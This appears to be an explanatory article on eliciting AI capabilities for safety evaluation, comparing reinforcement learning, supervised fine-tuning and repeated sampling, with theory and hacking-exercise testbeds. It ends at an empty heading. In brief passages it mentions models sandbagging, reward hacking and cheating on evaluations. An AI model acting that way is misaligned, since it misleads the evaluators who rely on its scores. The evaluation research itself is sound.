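# Reinforcement learning as a way to find out what an AI model can do, compared with supervised training and repeated sampling

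## What it means to elicit a capability, and the ways of doing it

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show an ability it already has but does not reliably display. Safety evaluators do this because developers and governments use test results to decide whether a model is fit for release, and a plain test can miss much of what a skilled or hostile user could get the model to do. The methods range from rewording a question to retraining the model. One of them, reinforcement learning (RL), trains the model on its own attempts at a task, making high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers already use RL on a large scale to improve models at mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether evaluators also need it, or whether cheaper methods would bring out the same abilities.

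### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose a model fails nine hacking exercises out of ten. It may lack the skill, or it may have refused on ethical grounds, called its tools in the wrong format, or stopped with most of its budget unused. In the last three cases, the score reflects how the model was tested rather than what it can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built its elicitation guidelines around this distinction (METR, 2024). It calls a failure "spurious" when a little training data, a better tool or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any other set of tasks. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or loses track of earlier information in a long task. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one set of tasks may hurt performance on another. For example,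 an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should fix every spurious failure or count the run as a success, and work on the real failures using a separate set of practice tasks. Any failures that remain count as failures. METR offered this as informed guesswork and had run no experiment to check that failures divide this way. It attributes real failures either to a limit of the model or to tools that are not yet good enough. An evaluator who has tried only prompting cannot tell which, because a failure that persists under every prompt may still disappear after some training.

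Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target for evaluators at the score a model could reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement here covers prompting, more computing power when the model is used, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with the best available elicitation. Nobody can measure this gap exactly because, according to the same document, there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance on a task.

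The gap matters most for a model whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are made public or stolen. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and the developer cannot take it back. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes many cases in which people have drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

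An elicited score can be treated as a lower or an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound, because a third party with better software, more compute or different hunches about the model may exceed it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on what the model will do in deployment. These positions are compatible, because a success proves that the model can do at least that well, while a failure limits the risk only if the evaluators tried harder than anyone who later gets hold of the model. Redwood Research therefore compares the testing team's labour and skill with those of its likely adversaries. An adversary who can run RL has an advantage over a team that did not, unless RL adds nothing to the methods the team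 tried. To address this concern, OpenAI trained its own gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as it could make them.

### Prompting and scaffolding

Every comparison of methods needs a starting point, which is the base model: the model as it stood before the training under discussion, whether or not it had earlier training of other kinds. (Many papers keep the term for a model that has learned only from raw text.)

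A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on its weights and on the context, which is everything the model has been given or has written so far. Prompting and scaffolding change the context but not the weights. A prompt may tell the model to split a task into parts or to reason at length before acting. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. It might run the model's commands on a computer, return the output and ask for the next command. Some scaffolds have several copies of a model criticise one another. METR's minimum setup gives the model room to reason, a command line whose output it can see, and some way of managing tasks too long to fit in the context.

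None of this requires more than ordinary access, so an outside evaluator or a malicious user will try it first. The effects can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts an observation by Apollo Research, another evaluation group, that models which fail without tools or worked examples often succeed with better support. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with a claim about how the testers elicited them.

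Prompting works only if somebody thinks of the right prompt and the model complies with it. Redwood Research lists several habits that can persist despite good prompting. A model may be averse to harmful tasks, imitate what a person would do instead of working out what would succeed, or underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Evaluators who suspect any of these have a reason to change the model's weights.

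### Repeated sampling

Because the model draws its tokens at random, two attempts at the same task can go quite differently, so an evaluator can try again. Each complete attempt, including every tool call and its result, is a rollout. Repeated sampling does not change the model. It requires enough compute for the attempts and a way to recognise success, ideally a verifier, which is an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded.

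The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. For each task the evaluator runs $n$ rollouts, with $n$ no smaller than $k$, counts the $c$ successes and computes

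$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over tasks. The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ rollouts from the $n$, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. One minus the fraction is therefore the share of picks with at least one success.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@100, is therefore about 63%.

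Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into $1-(1-p)^k$, instead of using the binomial estimator, gives a biased result. The difference is clear at small counts, such as two successes in 200 rollouts. That is an observed rate of 1%, for which the shortcut gives 63% at k = 100 and the estimator gives 75%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the estimator is correct on average and the shortcut is too low. Averaging over tasks can also mislead. If a benchmark score of 1% on single attempts reflects a 1% chance on every task, pass@100 is 63%, but if it reflects certain success on one task in a hundred and none on the rest, pass@100 is still 1%.

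Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues also tested a version with extra fine-tuning, which solved 37.7% with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when they picked a program that passed the problem's tests, but only 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model had given the highest average log-probability. Drawing n samples and keeping the one that a verifier or judge rates highest is called best-of-n, and in this experiment most of the gain over a single sample came from the verifier. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, which is equivalent to best-of-n with a perfect verifier.

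The samples also have to differ from each other. Temperature controls how random they are, and for one small model in the same paper, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes using extra compute in parallel, on many short rollouts, from using it serially, on one long rollout in which the agent can notice a mistake and recover. Pass@k measures only the gain from parallel use, so a fair test of what the base model can do without further training should also include long rollouts.

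### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights so that each token of an example solution becomes more probable given the tokens before it. It requires example solutions and access to either the weights or a developer's training service. The result depends heavily on who wrote the solutions.

Human experts can demonstrate a procedure that the model would never have found on its own, but they are expensive, and their way of working may not suit a model. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with a scoring function that participants can call as they work. AI agents called it about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the humans might lose a useful habit. For a similar reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero, the first version of the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1*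 (2025). It hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

The solutions can instead come from a stronger model, called the teacher, and SFT on them is called distillation. DeepSeek used distillation to pass R1's reasoning on to several smaller models. The method is convenient when a teacher exists, but there is none for the most capable model in the world. Distillation also makes it harder to compare SFT with RL. If the teacher learned a skill through RL, the student's success shows that SFT can transfer the skill, but not whether SFT could have produced it without RL.

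The remaining source is the model itself. In self-training, the trainer samples many attempts, keeps only those that pass a correctness check, and fine-tunes the model on them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates early versions of the idea, including a method called STaR, to 2022 and 2023. Self-training requires only a verifier and occasional successes, with no outside solutions, and it makes the model succeed more often.

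That is already close to RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes SFT, self-training and RL as versions of one formula that differ in where the training text comes from and how much weight each piece gets. In one experiment, DeepSeek compared self-training on attempts drawn once, from the starting model, with self-training on fresh attempts drawn from the model as it changed. The two methods performed similarly early on, but the fresh attempts later gave clearly better results on both mathematics benchmarks, as the trained model diverged from the starting model. RL always uses fresh or nearly fresh attempts, so an experiment that compares it with one round of self-training may attribute to the reward a gain that comes partly from newer data.

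### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

RL trains a model without ever showing it a solution. Lambert summarises the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, updating the weights to make the correct answers more likely, and going over the same questions again. SFT usually makes one or two passes over its data, while RL may make hundreds or thousands. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it runs tests on the code. According to OpenAI's documentation, its automatic graders can also give partial credit, with scores between 0 and 1.

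A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and DeepSeek used again for R1. One update goes as follows. The current model makes a group of $G$ rollouts on the same question. DeepSeek drew 64 per question in the earlier work and 16 for R1-Zero, where each training step took in 32 questions and so 512 rollouts. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. Next comes the comparison with the group. Each rollout receives an advantage

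$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its distance from the group's average reward in units of the group's standard deviation. If 2 rollouts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Each success then has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure one of about −0.38.

Finally, the algorithm updates the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change a rollout's probability, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then generates new groups of rollouts for the next update. PPO, an older algorithm, trained a second model of similar size to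 estimate the expected reward on each question. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

When all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's scores contribute nothing to training. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, only about one group of 16 in 600 contains a success. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, states that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve by this method. RL thus depends on the same rare successes as repeated sampling. Trainers can work around their scarcity by giving partial credit, or by starting with easier tasks and hoping the improvement carries over. Lambert reports that it often does, even to questions the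 model has never seen.

Details of the algorithm also affect which abilities an RL run elicits. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly every rollout fails or nearly every one succeeds. The original formula also averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both normalisations, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends it when answers keep getting longer but not more accurate. A disappointing RL run may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the training recipe was poor, much as a failed prompt may reflect a missing ability or a poor prompt.

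A model can learn to exploit the verifier that scores it, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's reasoning with fixed rules because it had found that a model under large-scale RL comes to exploit a learned judge. Automatic checks can be exploited too. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on its evaluations attempted to cheat, so a recorded success can overstate ability.

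Under the right conditions, RL can produce large gains. It raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. These scores are averages for single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether RL taught the model new mathematics or made reliable what the base model could already do, say, once in fifty tries. Lambert leans towards the second explanation, describing this kind of training as turning behaviours that rarely work in the base model into robust ones.

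### Hacking tasks as a testing ground

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which a player must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain several steps to reach a goal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used 71 CTFs and a range called The Last Ones, all from AISI's collections. A CTF counts as solved when the agent captures the flag, while The Last Ones is scored by progress through 32 milestones. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours.

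Checking a flag means comparing two strings, which takes almost no compute and needs no human judge. It also leaves little room for lucky guesses, which make the training signal noisy, according to OpenAI's guide. The same check can pick the winner among a thousand samples or supply the reward for a thousand rollouts, so hacking tasks suit both repeated sampling and reinforcement learning and allow a direct comparison between them. A real attacker often has a verifier too, because they can tell whether an intrusion gained access. Pass@k is a fairly realistic measure of the threat in such cases, although a live target, unlike a practice one, may notice the failed attempts.

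Ranges are harder to learn from. If an agent had a 90% chance of success at each of 32 steps, it would complete them all only about 3% of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, most groups of rollouts would then contain no successes. A trainer can address this by giving partial credit for milestones. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, milestones were used only for scoring, and the agents received feedback only on whether they had completed the task.

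CTFs are convenient but somewhat unrealistic. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes evaluators moving from isolated, staged challenges towards realistic environments, and cites a Stanford report's warning that models now take only months to saturate tests meant to last for years. Saturation also undermines comparisons between methods, because RL can't improve on a base model that already solves every task in the test.

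### The question in testable form

Researchers can test whether there is any task that a model solves after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning or through repeated sampling with comparable resources. They first need to define how to measure resources and what counts as failure.

METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, treats a score as a function of the resources used, which may be money, time or tokens. RL uses a lot of resources before the test. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, at 512 rollouts each, come to about 5.3 million rollouts, or about 26 for each training question. Training happens once and benefits every later task, whereas repeated sampling has to start again with each new task. An attacker might therefore reasonably prefer sampling for a single target and RL for ten thousand. A comparison that counts only the attempts made at test time leaves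 out the resources used in training, while one that assigns the whole training run to a single task makes RL look extremely wasteful. Studies need to state how they count the resources used in training.

A run of failures never proves that the success rate is zero. A hundred failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 3% per attempt, and at that rate another hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A curve of the base model's score against its budget is more informative. AISI points out that if the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound, and the base model might have matched a higher-scoring trained model if given a larger budget.

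## Theory: what reward training, demonstrations and repeated sampling can each reach

When a base model fails a task a hundred times in a row, an evaluator wants to know whether training would have changed the outcome. The evaluator can partly answer this before running any experiment, by using the base model's success rate to calculate how far an ideal RL run would raise that rate, how many samples would have the same effect, and how often a real run would produce a success to learn from.

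### The best result under a drift penalty

Many RL recipes reward success and also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the base model. For a given question, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model produces the response $y$, let $q(y)$ be the trained model's probability, and let $R(y)$ be the reward. The trainer then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

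KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(q(y)/p_0(y)\big)$ over responses drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that the base model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof of what the best $q$ looks like. Define

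$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at $q=q^*$ and nowhere else. The ideal trained model is therefore the base model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

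With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, every success gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the ideal trained model succeeds with probability

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A success rate of 1% becomes about 99.5%, while a rate of one in a million becomes only about 2%. The result is very sensitive to the penalty. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 squares the factor, which raises the one-in-a-million rate to 99.8%. Only a response with a probability of exactly zero is unreachable at every setting, and language models assign a nonzero probability to almost every string of tokens.

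In this idealized case, the success rate never falls on any question. In real runs it can. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found more questions on which a model had verified successes only before RL than questions on which it had them only afterward. The formula treats each question separately, but a real model answers all of them with the same weights, so an update that helps on one question can hurt on another.

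### The same shift by repeated sampling

Best-of-n also changes the distribution of responses. With a yes-or-no verifier, it succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. It selects among successful responses without favoring any, so it multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, just as the RL optimum does. For any question that the base model sometimes solves, some number of attempts gives essentially the same distribution as the RL optimum.

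| Base model's success rate | Success rate at the RL optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | Attempts at which best-of-n matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | about 540 |
| 0.01% | 69% | about 11,600 |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | about 22,000 |

For rare successes, $n$ attempts multiply the chance of success by nearly $n$, so the matching number approaches $e^{1/\beta}$.

The divergences point the same way. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that best-of-n diverges from the base model by at most

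$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, using a model that has two equally likely outputs, one right and one wrong. The divergence in this case never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit, giving 3.6 for a hundred samples and 12.8 for a million. A small divergence can thus correspond to a large number of samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same conversion for other kinds of reward, comparing RL under a divergence limit of $\Delta$ with best-of-n at $n=e^{\Delta}$.

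So a jump from 1% to 99% after penalised RL is no evidence of a new ability, since best-of-n with a few hundred samples from the base model would have done the same. Unlike a trained model, best-of-n needs a verifier each time someone uses it. Training may also help on questions outside the training set, which the formula does not cover.

### When every attempt fails

The optimum is where training would end up if it ran perfectly. A real run has to find successes by sampling, and if the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the run needs about a million rollouts on a question to expect one success.

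*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and both successes and failures with probability $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. GRPO needs groups with both, because it learns nothing when all the scores are equal. With 8 rollouts per group, about 8% of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1%, and about 0.08% do when it is 0.01%.

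A single success among seven failures gets a large advantage, so a rare behaviour can spread quickly once the model has found it. Until then, the question contributes nothing to training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups contribute nothing, which works out at about 8% for groups of eight. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on competition mathematics, also with groups of eight, in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced no variation in reward. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late, though it includes groups in which every rollout succeeded.

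The signal vanishes because GRPO compares each rollout only with others in its group. PPO has a second model that estimates the expected reward, and Oh and colleagues point out that this model still learns when every attempt in a group fails. However, PPO too can reinforce a success only when there is one. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that when a whole group fails, training makes those attempts less likely. With groups of four on school mathematics problems, this raised the score from 28.4% under Dr. GRPO to 73.8%. With groups of eight the difference was much smaller, 81.7% against 85.8%. Making failed attempts less likely shifts probability to other attempts, but doesn't direct it towards the solution. This should help much more when a model has only a few bad habits to unlearn than when there are millions of ways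 to go wrong.

Trainers can also use more of a failed attempt than its score. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a question on which all eight rollouts failed. Four used up their budget without running the code interpreter, one was cut off after a single failed call, and three ended with programs that had the same kind of mistake. GRPO would discard the group. The paper's method instead trains the model to imitate a teacher model that is given what those failures revealed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a reference solution, which makes success common enough to learn from. Both methods are still RL in a broad sense, but the second requires an existing solution.

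### How much the base model must already contain

Theorists use the word coverage for how much probability a base model gives to good responses, and several recent results make it the main determinant of cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest ratio between the probability that the optimal model gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it. Call this ratio $C$. It is roughly the number of samples one would have to draw before meeting a good response by chance. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

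$$\min\left\{C,\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the second term is again about 22,000.

Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm designed to find informative responses can need only a modest number of reward checks, even when coverage is poor. It still has to generate the candidate responses, so it reduces checking but not computation. In a hacking exercise, where checks take almost no effort, reducing computation would be more useful. The results assume that a model's preferences are a linear function of fixed features, which roughly corresponds to training only its last layer.

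Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a similar linear model and draw the line more sharply. Each question has exactly one correct response, $N$ tokens long, with $k$ choices for each token, and a margin $\gamma$ separates the right token from the wrong ones. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, a variant of RL can raise it to $1-\varepsilon$ using a number of reward checks that grows as

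$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If the base model does no better than random guessing, $1/\alpha$ is $k^N$. With ten choices for each of twenty tokens, that is $10^{20}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no other algorithm that sees only the final outcome can do substantially better in the worst case.

The barrier disappears if the reward arrives after every token. The number of attempts needed then grows with $N\times k$, which is 200 in the same example. Neither result transfers directly to real tasks. A hacking exercise usually has many sequences of commands that lead to the flag, rather than one correct response, and most trainers don't have a check that is right at every step. But the gap between $10^{20}$ and 200 explains why partial credit matters so much on long tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit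 Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same search barrier for long tasks with outcome-only rewards, and cites experiments in which RL worked best at the edge of a model's competence, on problems that were neither already solved nor impossible.

Reward training can also fail when the base model's success rate is above zero. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs cases in which flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. If the base model rarely picks the correct intermediate step, that step doesn't noticeably increase the reward, so training reinforces the flawed reasoning and gets stuck there. With the same training, a better base model learns the correct reasoning.

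The theory is more complete for repeated sampling than for RL. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. It says only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO.

### Accessible support and the line between elicitation and creation

A base model gives almost every response some probability, so almost any behaviour is strictly possible for it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, optimisation and drift. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and capability creation if it changes the set so that the model can produce behaviours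 it previously could not reach.

They distinguish four regimes:

- **Covered by demonstrations.** The base model already produces the behaviour fairly reliably and the training data contain plenty of examples. Following instructions and keeping to a format often belong here. SFT and RL both stabilise the behaviour and may end up looking much alike.
- **Rare but reachable.** The behaviour almost never appears in a single attempt but does appear in many. RL can produce a dramatic jump in the score, which is easy to mistake for a new ability.
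- **Behind a barrier.** Success requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or work with several tools. Ordinary sampling loses the thread, and progress requires a change in how the model generates its attempts, such as search, feedback on steps or interaction with an environment.
- **Out of reach.** Neither demonstrations nor the model's own attempts ever touch the behaviour. There is nothing to copy and nothing to reward, so progress requires new information or a different model.

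A rare behaviour and one behind a barrier are both unlikely responses, but intermediate feedback removes a barrier. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of success. A complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries. If the model can find out after each step whether it worked, and retry from there, it needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Intermediate feedback also accounts for the difference between $10^{20}$ and 200 in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem.

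Li and Liu conclude that knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL is not enough to tell whether training created an ability. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can bring in behaviours the base model would never have produced, and RL held close to the base model may only amplify behaviours it already had. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and they say there is no unique way to estimate accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce within a given budget. The same gain can count as creation if the budget is a hundred attempts and as elicitation if it is a million. This is tolerable for a safety evaluator because adversaries have budgets too, but a claim to have found a new ability is incomplete without the number of attempts.

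### Why the source of the demonstrations matters

Unlike the optimum in the tilted formula, the optimum of SFT does not depend on $p_0$. SFT minimises the average of $-\log p(y)$ over the demonstrations, so its optimum is the distribution that the demonstrations came from. A response influences RL training in proportion to the probability that the model produces it, whereas its influence in SFT is proportional to how often it occurs in the data. A solution that the model would write once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly never turn up in an RL run, but if someone supplies it, SFT gives it the same weight as any other demonstration.

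In principle, then, SFT can reach further than RL, but in practice it is limited by its demonstrations, and the loss function doesn't specify where those come from. Li and Liu call a comparison between SFT and RL ill-defined if it leaves out the source of the demonstrations. If RL beats SFT trained on a few mediocre human solutions, the result mostly reflects the quality of those solutions.

A yes-or-no reward also carries less information than a demonstration, which specifies every token. The reward supplies at most one bit per rollout, and only about 0.08 bits on average at a 1% success rate. But the extra information in a demonstration does not always help. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that RL separates the useful signal cleanly from noise, because whatever is irrelevant to success averages out over many fresh attempts. SFT must treat all tokens as equally informative,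 and it learns the demonstrator's incidental habits along with the method.

According to an old slogan, SFT memorises while RL generalises. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a shallow model and a single training update, that both methods reach high accuracy on problems like those in the training set. RL gains an advantage on unfamiliar prompts by exploring and spreading its probability over several correct answers, while SFT's performance on them depends on its training data. This setting is far simpler than a real training run, but the theorem does show that the slogan doesn't hold for the two loss functions in every case.

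### Self-training as the control

To isolate what RL contributes, an experiment has to compare it with a method that learns from solutions from the same source. Self-training is such a method because its demonstrations are the model's own verified solutions.

The mathematical link is close. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal RL model becomes the base model restricted to its successful responses. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), self-training on samples from the base model aims at exactly that distribution. The first steps agree as well. If $P$ is the model's success rate on a question, the expected update under plain RL with rewards of 0 and 1 follows

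$$\nabla P=\sum_{y\text{ succeeds}}p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

Self-training raises the log-probability of each success it draws, which gives the same sum when averaged over all the draws. Subtracting a baseline, such as the group's average reward, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction.

RL differs from training on a pool of verified solutions after the first step, because RL keeps sampling from the updated model. RL also learns from failed attempts, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that leaving them out hurts training on hard problems, where there may be few successes to learn from. The two methods also weight questions differently. The pool contains many answers to easy questions, whereas GRPO gives no weight to any question that the model always gets right.

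Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the effect of these differences. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on computer-generated counting problems with GRPO and with self-training, using the same questions and verifier. To make the comparison fair, he tried nine combinations of settings for self-training on each of three sets of questions, but only one recipe for GRPO, which had no drift penalty. On problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% and self-training 66.9%, a gap of 10.9 points. On two other sets of questions, where both methods also used the same number of rollouts (19,200), the gaps were 8.4 and 9.2 points. Three rounds of self-training, each sampling from the latest model, narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points.

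Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where it raised accuracy from 29% to as much as 58%, while self-training left accuracy roughly unchanged. Part of the difference is probably that, in the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 solutions retained for self-training answered hard questions. RL improved accuracy more than self-training on this task, but it did not extend the range of problems the model could solve. The base model solved 98% of a test sample within 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved slightly fewer. Although Chaudhry tested only one small model on one synthetic task, comparing only single-attempt scores would have led to the wrong conclusion about new abilities.

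### The case that RL goes further

The main argument for RL as a source of new abilities is that checking a solution is often far easier than writing one, so a verifier can reward a strategy that nobody has demonstrated. Li and Liu accept this, but they credit the search and interaction around the reward, not the reward itself. The distinction may not matter much to an evaluator, because running RL on a hacking environment includes that interaction, and what matters for safety is whether the whole process finds something that other methods miss.

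In long interactive tasks at a command line, a model reads files and error messages that its weights could not have contained, so its later steps depend on new information. But a base model gets the same information if an evaluator lets it use the same tools, so interaction alone does not favour RL. Oh and colleagues expected training to matter most for tool use, but they found that base models with a light scaffold often overtook their post-trained counterparts within 128 attempts. The developers of the post-trained models had not fully disclosed their training methods, so the result concerns post-training in general more than RL in particular.

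Oh and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which training pushes a fraction $\lambda$ of tasks to certain success or certain failure, whatever their starting success rates, and leaves the rest unchanged. The benefit of retrying then falls by the same fraction, so if $\lambda$ is 70%, only 30% of the base model's benefit from retries remains. The assumption that tasks move regardless of their starting success rates is strong, and it conflicts with the tilted optimum, under which no task would move towards failure.

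One advantage of RL over repeated sampling is that its gains accumulate. Suppose a task requires two independent skills, and the model succeeds at each 1% of the time. Repeated sampling solves the task once in 10,000 attempts, and that rate never improves. If RL can use easier tasks to raise the first skill to 90%, the combined rate becomes 0.9%. The model then succeeds often enough for groups of rollouts to contain successes, so training can start on the second skill. RL could eventually reach behaviours this way that no realistic number of samples from the base model would contain, provided there are intermediate tasks that the model can already sometimes solve.

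The tilted formula depends on the drift penalty, which is also weaker in practice than the theory suggests. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, lists several other projects that left the penalty out and two that kept it and still reported substantial gains. In one project, Skywork-OR1, the penalty held the model so close to its reference model that its AIME score stopped improving. Without the penalty ($\beta=0$), any model that always succeeds is optimal, however far it is from the base model.

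*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. If each stage reached its optimum at $\beta=0.1$, a success rate of one in a million would rise to 2% in the first stage and to 99.8% in the second. Updating the reference or dropping the penalty removes the limit on where training can end, but training still has to find a first success, so exploration is the tighter constraint in modern recipes.

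Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, dispute the view that RL only makes a model's most likely answers more likely. Using the same RL framework, they rewarded correct answers in some runs and answers that were likely under the base model in others. Rewarding likelihood made training unstable. One 3-billion-parameter model reached 63.5% on a mathematics test and then fell to 19.6%, because the most likely answers tend to be short. Rewarding correctness brought the same model to 66.9%. With a newer model on harder problems, rewarding correctness consistently worked better.

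These results refute the idea that confidence alone explains the gains from RL. They don't show whether RL creates new abilities, because a reward for correctness can also work by making correct but unlikely answers more likely. Mittal and colleagues compared single-attempt accuracy, which can rise in either case.

### What only measurement can settle

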